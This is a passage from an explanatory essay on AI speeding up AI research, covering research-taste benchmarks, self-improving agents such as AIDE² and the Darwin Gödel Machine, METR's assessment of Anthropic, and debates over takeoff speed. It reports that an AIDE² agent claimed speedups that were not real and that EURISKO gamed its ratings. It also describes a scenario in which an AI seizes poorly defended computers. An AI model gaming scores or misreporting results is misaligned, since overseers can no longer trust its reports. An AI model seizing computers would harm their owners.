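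Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as this standard, equivalent to needing about 17 hours to reach the score that the best expert reached in 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because results varied enormously from task to task. The comparison was demanding because it set the model's typical run against the best human run. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, while an expert's cost $9,123, most of it salary.

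The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final solutions has doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be true because progress is slow late in a run. Suppose an expert scores 0.9 after 20 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that is always 0.1 ahead reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient even though its solutions are only slightly better. Efficiency matters a great deal to a company short of chips, but the trend in quality is a better guide to whether models are finding things that experts would miss.

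The tasks also give clearer feedback than most research does. Every Researcher could see a quick, accurate score after each experiment, whereas real researchers often have to devise their own measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the rule. Still, a drop of about half is roughly what one would expect if models depend on having a definite measure to optimise.

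People were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. It also tended to bundle several training runs into one experiment, while people usually changed one thing at a time.

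To check whether the models had any new ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI compare 540 of the models' official submissions with the published literature. It found no entirely new component in any of them, or in about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. It found none in the experts' submissions either, classing 20% as adjustments to known recipes, 72% as combinations of known methods and 8% as modifications of them. The tasks evidently reward skilful recombination, so they do not test whether models can invent. The results do show that recombination is enough to beat a good researcher on problems of this size.

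*TasteVal* also gives some direct evidence on whether thinking can make up for a shortage of chips. Opus 5.0 used its computing budget more efficiently the more it reasoned. In one version, it had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. It started to predict results and set conditions for abandoning a run. It was 1.38 times as efficient as before and cost 53% more, though the confidence interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is wide enough to include no gain. More thinking can probably replace some experiments, but this result doesn't show how far it would help a million researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips.

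A perfect researcher would know an experiment's result without needing to run it. Models are improving more slowly at predicting results. Jaffe and Sherburn asked them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier results from the same run. The best models have closed about half the gap between naively guessing that the score will stay the same and the best accuracy that random variation allows. At the present rate, they would close 90% of it in October 2030.

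If better taste carries over to frontier research, it strengthens the feedback loop in a way that Cunningham and colleagues left out of their estimate. Since December 2025, models have used experiments about 16% more efficiently for each extra point on the ECI. Jaffe and Sherburn added this to the economists' model. If AI directs all the experiments and no research money goes to people, progress in algorithms sustains itself for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the benefit of better AI researchers. If people still receive a third of the money, progress sustains itself only for the upper half of those values, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. Like Forethought's estimate, the result depends on full automation. It also assumes that taste improves as fast in a data centre full of chips as on a single chip.

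*TasteVal* leaves out the choice of which problem to work on, where Anthropic has said that Claude is furthest behind people. Anthropic has a separate benchmark for a similar skill, called TASTE. In it, the model sees 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and has to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other human researchers agree with these labels about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model in the original comparison, scored 60% at maximum reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. This result is much weaker than the one on experiments, but the standard is weaker too, since researchers' preferences don't show which projects succeeded. The researchers also agreed with each other little more often than chance before Anthropic had them discuss their ratings and discarded the less confident ones.

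Some systems attempt the whole research process. Chan and colleagues mention an automated pipeline that produced its own ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. They call it an early proof of concept. That is about right, because reviewers judge whether a paper is sound and interesting enough to present, and most papers that pass never improve anyone's model.

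### An agent that rewrites another agent

In July 2026 the start-up Weco announced AIDE², which it presented as the first experimental evidence of recursive self-improvement. In the system's inner loop, a research agent works on problems in machine learning and algorithm design by writing programs, testing them and refining the promising ones. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code, including its instructions and search strategy, and keeps a new version only if it beats the previous best. According to the technology site Noqta, the outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and the inner one on Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model.

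AIDE² ran for eight days without human intervention. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷's account of Weco's report, it completed 100 rounds, rejected about 90% of the proposed changes and kept seven successively better versions. The final agent beat the one that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years, on three benchmarks that were not used to select versions. Each evaluation had a fixed computing budget, so a version could not win just by using more chips. The separate benchmarks and fixed budget are good precautions, and beating two years of manual tuning in eight days is impressive, but the results come from the company that sells the technology and still need independent replication.

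Weco also hid the scores that decided which versions survived, because such systems readily learn to cheat. An early version of the inner agent reported many kernel speedups that weren't real. Hidden tests reduced the cheating in AIDE² but didn't eliminate it. Huxiu describes a much earlier case in EURISKO, a 1981 program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own rules of thumb. One of its rules earned a nearly perfect rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something useful.

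The eight-day run was not recursive in the full sense. The outer agent stayed the same throughout, so the seven improvements to the inner agent never helped to find the eighth. The two underlying language models did not change either. Weco had automated the work of an engineer who improves a research tool, which counts as RSI in the broad sense, but the run did not test whether the improved tool would do that engineer's work better.

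### Is the improved system better at improving?

An AI has improved if version 2 scores higher than version 1. The improvement is recursive only if version 2 is also better than version 1 at producing version 3. A fair test gives both versions the same system to improve, with the same budget and time, and compares the results.

Weco ran a test of this kind and uses a scale to describe the results. At Level 1, self-improvement is more cost-effective than human engineering. At Level 2, the improved agent is also better at making improvements. At Level 3, progress keeps speeding up on a constant budget. To test for Level 2, Weco put an improved agent in charge of the outer loop, which makes the improvements. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that the improved agent found good solutions sooner than the original had, but that its best solution was no better. Weco claimed to have reached only Level 1.

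The result is ambiguous because something other than the improver may have set the limit. Both outer agents were rewriting the code around a language model they could not change, which may allow only limited gains. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), from the University of Cambridge, explains that a self-improving agent also slows down or stalls once it has learned everything that a fixed benchmark can measure. A Cambridge team has proposed a method for getting past this limit. Until someone repeats Weco's test with a harder benchmark or a stronger underlying model, we can't tell whether the improved agent was merely quicker or had reached one of these limits.

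Results from an earlier system were more positive. *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes a coding agent that Sakana AI developed with Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia. The agent rewrites its own code. The system keeps an archive of variants, picks one, has it modify itself after reading its own code and its record of failures, and tests the new version on programming problems. Because rewriting an agent is itself a programming task, an agent that programs better should also be better at the next rewrite.

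The developers tested this by running the system with and without recursion. In the full system, each agent modified itself, and the score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. When a fixed agent made all the modifications instead, the score reached only 39%, so recursion increased the gain from 19 points to 30. This is evidence of recursion, though in favourable conditions, because the benchmark measured almost the same skill that an agent needed for the next rewrite. The agent gave itself better tools for editing files and learned to compare several candidate solutions, but the underlying language model again stayed fixed.

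Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that an agent's score on programming problems is an unreliable sign of how good its successors will be. They propose judging an agent by the scores of its descendants instead. If the same holds for frontier models, a steep rise in benchmark scores could overstate or understate the progress of the feedback loop.

PostTrainBench Lite is the closest thing to a test of recursion for frontier models, because it scores an AI by the quality of the model it trains. With the same chip and the same five hours, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5, so the newer model was better at improving other models, at least small ones. But OpenAI's researchers built Sol with help from earlier models, and the test cannot separate those models' contribution from the researchers'. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents wrote the changes themselves, but they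 changed a much smaller part of what makes an AI capable.

Even a clear pass would not show that acceleration would sustain itself, because the remaining improvements might be getting harder to find faster than the AI gets better at finding them. Weco's scale includes a Level 3 for this reason, and Weco has not claimed to have reached it.

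## How much AI speeds up research inside AI companies

An AI company could have a model that does well on all these tests and still improve its products no faster than before, perhaps because its researchers spend the time they save waiting for chips. Finding out whether progress has sped up requires data from inside a company. Anthropic published its own figures in June and August 2026, and METR spent eleven weeks that autumn examining Anthropic's internal data.

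The best-known numbers measure different things. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software. In March, Anthropic's researchers guessed that they got about four times as much done with AI as without it. METR judged that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. All three could be right, because a speedup in coding produces a smaller speedup in research, which produces a still smaller speedup in model improvement.

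### What it means that Claude writes 80% of the code

Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, meaning changes that have become part of the codebase, was in the low single digits of percent before Claude Code, the company's programming agent, came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because it measures the amount of code rather than its quality.

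If AI writes 80% of the code, research becomes less than five times as fast, because coding is only part of a researcher's work. Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and the other 20 reading results, planning and talking to colleagues. If AI takes over 80% of the code and the researcher spends no time on that part, coding falls to 4 hours. The researcher then finishes the week's work in 24 hours, 1.67 times as fast as before. If checking the AI's code takes another 4 hours, the speedup falls to 1.43 times. If AI wrote all the code instantly and none of it needed checking, the researcher would work twice as fast.

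AI's share of the work can also rise without saving time. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic says such work would otherwise not have been done, so the fixes were useful but did not save four years.

Anthropic's two figures are also a little odd together. If total code output were eight times what it was in 2024 and Claude wrote exactly 80% of it, people would still be writing 1.6 times as much code by hand as they wrote in total in 2024. But one employee told Anthropic that they hadn't written any for about five months. Claude's real share is probably well above 80%, and the exact percentage is weak evidence about speed either way.

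Code quality is another worry. According to METR's *Notes*, a list of its shorter studies, open-source maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench. Anthropic's count leaves out rejected changes, which helps, but Claude now also reviews proposed changes, so the standard for merging is no longer entirely human. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

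### How much faster the research goes

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated how much total research output would rise if researchers produced eight times as much code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps them with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, their research output is then multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

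This is more than the twofold limit in the 40-hour example because the work stays the same in that example. If researchers needed code and everything else in fixed proportions, they could use at most twice as much code. People at Anthropic merged eight times as much, so they must have changed how they work, unless most of the extra code is worthless. One of them told METR that people used to skip experiments that would have taken a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas.

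Kwa's estimate hardly depends on how well code can replace other kinds of research work. If code is a poor replacement, researchers soon have all they can use and turn to other tasks, so the eightfold rise implies that AI made coding much faster. In one such case, researchers code 23 times as fast and spend only 17% of their time on it. If code is a good replacement, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a fourfold speedup is enough. Their total output rises about 2.8-fold in the first case and 3.1-fold in the second.

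The value of the new code matters much more. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task with AI as without it. If that holds at Anthropic, the eightfold increase in code amounts to about a 4.4-fold increase in tasks completed. Kwa also adjusts for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, which lowers the estimated gain in research output to about twofold. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5-fold, though Kwa warns that others at METR disagree.

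Anthropic's researchers reported a higher figure, a fourfold gain in output. This was the median guess of 130 people, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true gain was somewhat lower. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines a fourfold gain more strictly. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but could do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in every hour. Redwood considered it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

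People may also work faster without achieving proportionally more. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) reported a median speedup of three times, but a gain of only 1.4 to 2 times in the value of their work. When a task takes less time, people do more of it, including versions that were hardly worth doing. Kwa mentions a colleague who habitually redoes a project's whole statistical method for one sanity check.

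Anthropic has evidence that Claude contributes more than code. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI, and asks the model to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. This is a remarkable result on a narrow task. Nobody could make the training of a frontier model 52 times cheaper in the same way, because experts have already removed most of the waste.

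In another experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety: getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The agents also spent roughly ten times as many hours as the two researchers, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

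Claude's judgement about what to do next is improving more slowly. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session ended, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. Anthropic had picked moments when people chose badly, so 64% is not very high.

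### What METR measured at Anthropic

For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR first measured how quickly Anthropic's models had improved, and then tried to work out why. Several researchers, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Claude, mostly for analysing the data.

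METR did not try out the unreleased models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. But METR saw those models' scores and the dates when most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and the same rate of progress before and after it. The unreleased models' scores and access dates make that explanation much harder to believe.

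In METR's main analysis, scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. The 95% confidence interval for that ratio is 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval understates the uncertainty. It allows for errors in each model's score but not for METR's choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). The statistical model behind the index also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. If the hardest tasks are assumed to be far harder than the rest, rather than slightly harder, solving them counts as a much larger improvement. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

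When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the early scores are too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an error. Anthropic also had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which would make any later recovery look like a larger change of pace.

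METR considered other evidence besides the index, including some that Anthropic would not let it publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how far the doubling extends to messier work.

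The finding seems more credible because METR's team, according to Mowshowitz, had not predicted a substantial acceleration. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in its report on Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR had Anthropic's records and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the faster rise in scores. More compute makes a model better, and Anthropic had been using more every year, but steady growth in compute would produce steady growth in scores. Compute could explain the faster rise only if it had grown faster after October 2025 than before.

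METR is much less sure what is causing the acceleration. Its subjective guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes played a large part when it began in late 2025. If the pace of research has doubled, for example, it would now be about 1.2 times the original pace without AI's help. The 80% figure is unrelated to the share of code that Claude writes. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share of the acceleration, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

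Caution is warranted because the pace of progress has nearly doubled before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI found that from April 2024 the best score on its index grew 90% faster than over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the first reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem at length before answering. A second discovery of that kind could have produced the acceleration at Anthropic, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a speedup caused by AI. METR presumably considered this, but Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and did not take part in the assessment, writes that Anthropic redacted its reasons for crediting AI.

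Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects more specifically that ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the chips researchers use for experiments. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them more chips. Using Greenblatt's formula, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45, Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. As a rough check, if labour and experimental compute grow by the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the result under this formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

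Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, which is weaker evidence than figures for what it did. One could also object that AI still caused the acceleration indirectly if it is the reason Anthropic bought the chips. But the distinction matters for self-sustaining acceleration, because the extra chips come from outside the research loop. Acceleration that depends on them would also be easier to stop, and Tadepalli counts the result in favour of regulating the computing power that companies use for research.

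### Why doubled progress takes more than doubled research

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate this speedup at about ten times.

AI's help with research speeds up the improvement of algorithms but not the growth of training compute. Suppose compute and algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year. To double the total to four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast. If algorithms had instead supplied two thirds of the original progress, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast.

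Better algorithms in turn come from both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and that computing power for experiments keeps growing only at its old rate. Then researchers who work four times as fast find improvements only twice as fast, and finding them three times as fast takes nine times the labour. The table applies the same two steps to the whole range that would not have surprised METR.

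| Pace of progress, compared with before | Pace of improvement in algorithms | Speed of research labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45–1.6 times | 2.1–2.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6–1.8 times | 2.6–3.2 times |
| 2 times | 2.5–3 times | 6–9 times |
| 3 times | 4–5 times | 16–25 times |

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra thinks the speedup has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. The 15% threshold of Cunningham and colleagues is based on the same reasoning. After several months of faster progress, this adjustment raises Cotra's range of four to nine times to perhaps ten.

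A tenfold speedup in this sense is worth more than ten times the staff, because a larger staff would have to divide up the work. Cotra compares the speedup to a bubble in which every researcher experiences ten days for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have matched it by hiring any number of people.

Cotra notes that the tenfold figure agrees surprisingly well with Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. Linch (2026) also puts the two numbers side by side in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*. But METR collected the 12 from informal polls in which people voted with emoji on Slack, and treated it as very loose evidence. The tenfold figure is just as loose, because it falls quickly if progress has sped up by less than METR thinks, as the table shows. If progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, which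 is what METR got from all developers' models, research labour would be only about three times as fast.

Kwa's calculation from the code also gives a result at the lower end. In Greenblatt's formula, labour that is 2.8 times as productive makes software progress about 1.8 times as fast, which would make overall progress 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast. Kwa used data from the spring and counted only AI's help with coding, so the true figure was probably higher by October. Still, the best estimates from what researchers produce and from how fast the models improve differ slightly, though a pace somewhat below double would fit both.

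### OpenAI and the count of discoveries

OpenAI has disclosed less about how its research has changed, but its figures suggest a similar gap between activity and results. Its researchers' token use has grown far faster than the number of experiments they run, and its models are much better at fixing bugs in its research than at finding better ways to train even a small model.

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced internal goals of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, though he said the company might fail to meet them. An intern presumably works on questions that someone else has chosen, so only the second goal comes close to full automation of AI research. According to a joint statement that Clark reprinted, the leading AI companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Its signatories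 include people from OpenAI and the chief executive of Anthropic.

Counting discoveries is a way to look for acceleration without relying on any company's internal data. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether AI had raised the rate. Discovery counts measure results, whereas lines of code and tokens measure only effort. The method suits mathematics better than AI research, because mathematicians publish their theorems while AI companies keep their best training methods secret. A public record could therefore miss the discoveries that would contribute to recursive self-improvement. A raw count also gives a minor software flaw the same weight as a major new algorithm.

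### Anthropic's threshold and its redactions

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. According to Cotra's summary, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI doing research rather than from more compute or other inputs.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. The private version that METR read was less definite still, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible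 we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR is surely right, since no method available to it or Anthropic can distinguish 1.97 from 2.

Anthropic's statement does not strictly contradict METR's later finding, because Anthropic compared its pace of research with what it would be without AI, whereas METR compared the present pace with the past. If research is now twice as fast as before, but would be 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, then AI has sped it up by a factor of about 1.7, which is less than double.

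METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which is meant to give early warning. Cotra thinks that, by METR's account, Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic said in the November filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

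METR had been more critical of the previous risk report, from February. METR accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from elsewhere. It found that Anthropic's survey of its staff provided very little evidence, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

This record is some reason to trust METR's judgement, which readers have to rely on because they cannot check most of the evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Mowshowitz, the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found nothing that would clearly stop progress from accelerating further over the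 next year. This is perhaps its most important finding for anyone who expects a self-sustaining loop, but outsiders can't see how METR reached it.

METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasons, and wrote that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying they protected details that could show other companies how to go faster. That may be true, but a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such details secret even if they couldn't help anyone go faster. Mowshowitz welcomed the report despite the redactions, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the rest.

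The stock market listing gives critics another reason for suspicion. Tom's Hardware pointed out that the figures in *When AI builds itself* were Anthropic's own, unaudited, and published days after the company filed to go public. Investors might well pay more for a company whose product is speeding up its own development. But an exaggerated speedup would bring Anthropic closer to a threshold in its own safety policy, and in August, before the listing, its public report gave a more cautious impression than its private one. The incentive to impress investors is a better reason to discount the eightfold rise in code, which Anthropic itself published with a warning, than METR's estimate.

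## How soon and how suddenly

People who expect recursive self-improvement have never agreed on how fast it will go. Takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, has a starting date, a length and an end point, which can vary independently. It could begin next year and last a decade, or begin in 2050 and last a month. It could also stall when AI is only a little better than the best human researchers. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled is evidence about the starting date, but much weaker evidence about the length or end point.

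### The 2008 debate

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the blog posts in which Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in late 2008. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it is productive enough to dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

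The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team invented the mouse, and in 1968 it showed hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its tools never made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson thought this was because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why a single AI or a small team of AIs would be an exception. Information also leaks between competitors, which he thought was the main reason no single group had captured most of the gains from farming or industry. On this view, AI could still speed up growth enormously, but across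 many firms at once.

Yudkowsky expected one project's AI to get far ahead of all the others, in weeks or hours rather than years. He thought progress would come in jumps, and that recursion would amplify each one. An AI might suddenly get much more computing power by renting it or by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Human ancestors took about five million years to grow brains five times as large, whereas an AI might expand onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Every later improvement would then run on all that hardware, so an AI that had been improving slowly might start to improve explosively. He expected the biggest jump when the AI understood AI theory as well as human researchers do and could redesign itself from first principles. Because so many jumps were possible, he didn't believe mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff.

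The two also disagreed about what kind of AI to expect. Yudkowsky took Hanson to be imagining many specialised AIs that traded skills with one another, though he warned that he might be misrepresenting Hanson's view. Yudkowsky thought such specialists unlikely, because an AI that did biology research as people do would need a whole mind, which could learn other jobs too. He compared an AI that could do only one such job to an economy that could make only toasters. He also thought that AIs of different designs would have trouble exchanging what they had learned, so most of the leader's discoveries would not spread to the others.

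Much of this depends on whether ability in AI comes from a few crucial discoveries or from thousands of small ones. Hanson himself listed this among the factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest.

### Christiano's slow takeoff, which is not very slow

Paul Christiano, who later helped invent the standard method of training AI from human feedback, became the best-known defender of gradual takeoff among people worried about AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that somebody will build a slightly worse AI first, because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. If that AI is nearly as useful, it will already have transformed the world by the time the better one arrives.

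The same reasoning applies to recursive self-improvement. Before any AI can redesign itself very well, a less capable one will do it badly, and an even less capable one will help people redesign AI. The feedback loop therefore strengthens gradually instead of starting suddenly.

Nuclear weapons are the main historical exception, since no slightly worse atomic bomb had transformed warfare first. The best counterargument comes from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains about a quarter the size of ours and almost no technology, so a fairly small change in brains seems to have made an enormous difference. Christiano replied that evolution didn't select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, but AI companies try to make every model as useful as they can, so an AI at the chimpanzee stage would be far more useful than a chimpanzee. This is a good answer, though it assumes that developers know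 how to make a model as useful as it could be.

Christiano also proposed a test, under which a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now, so his slow takeoff would be much faster than any growth in history. According to AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries.

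In a comment in *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, Christiano explained how close slow and fast takeoffs can be. Suppose people's output stays at 100 while AI's output triples every year. When AI's output reaches 100, the total is 200, and a year later it is 400. In the four years before AI reaches 100, the total rises from about 101 to 200. A little growth in people's own output would make this a full doubling, so the takeoff would just barely count as slow. If AI's output grew fivefold every year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced a third as much as people. The economy would have grown by only about a third in the previous four years, so the takeoff would count as fast.

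Christiano still gave the fast case about a one in three chance when he debated Yudkowsky in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In the later comment he raised this to 40–50%, but nearly all of that probability was for cases close to the boundary. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about how much would change before the most powerful systems arrived.

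### What has happened since

Yudkowsky is easier to grade than most forecasters because he listed several paths AI might take. On one, programmers with only partial insight create a mind that does many tasks well but can't handle AI theory. Researchers then improve it fairly smoothly, using huge amounts of hardware. He considered this path unlikely and said it would count somewhat against him, but it describes the past several years fairly well. Several companies have models of similar ability, and ideas pass between the companies. Companies can also train one model on another's output, a technique called distillation, so what one AI has learned can be transferred to another more easily than he expected.

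Yudkowsky was right about generality. The same model can write software and prove theorems, and an economy of narrow specialist systems has not appeared. Hanson also seems to have expected people to copy human brains into computers before they built AI that could rival those brains, which now looks very unlikely. His emphasis on small insights has held up better, since most improvements in how models are trained still come from trial and error.

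Nobody has yet tested Yudkowsky's central prediction. He expected the biggest jump when AI can do AI theory as well as researchers can, a point models are only now approaching. Smooth progress before that point is weak evidence about whether progress will stay smooth afterwards.

Christiano's argument fits the record best so far. AI helped a little with AI research, then a lot, well before it could do all of the work. But his economic test may not turn out as he expected. The world economy has come nowhere near doubling in four years. In his comment he thought a slow takeoff very likely if AI revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars first, but less certain if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions. OpenAI's annual revenue was running at about $20 billion at the end of 2025. If AI takes over its own research in the next year or two, its abilities will have improved gradually, but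 most of the economic effects will still be to come.

### The argument doesn't need an overnight change

The argument for RSI requires only that AI progress speed up once AI does the research, and keep speeding up until AI is far ahead of people. Many people believe RSI means an AI that goes from harmless to godlike overnight. Yudkowsky did describe something like this in 2008, when he wrote of hours and of hardware that grows five-thousandfold in five minutes, but that was one person's view of how the process would go.

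Most proponents who publish numbers expect this to take years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo give median estimates of about two years and one year, respectively, for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* reports Tom Davidson's prediction for the wider economy, that AI would need about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and up to another year to become significantly superhuman. Davidson himself gave about a 10% chance that the first stage would take less than three months and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. The central estimates of all three men fall into Bostrom's middle category, months or years, rather than his "fast takeoff", which takes minutes to days.

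A gradual change can still be alarming. Scott Alexander compares it to the face of Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher than the next but nobody would want to ski down. A year is also short compared with the time most governments take to pass a law.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that takeoff is more likely to be slow if it starts early. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loose term for AI that can do most of what people can.) One reason is that if researchers discover the crucial methods late, they will have far more chips to run them on, which is the kind of sudden windfall Yudkowsky described. Neither the starting date nor the length of takeoff determines how capable AI becomes, which depends on how soon returns diminish and where the physical limits lie.

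### What forecasters expect now

The best-known forecast is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI takes over coding at an AI company early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year. The takeoff happens in stages, with each AI doing more of the work on the next. For example, a stage that would take unaided people five years would take one year if the AI available at the time made research five times faster.

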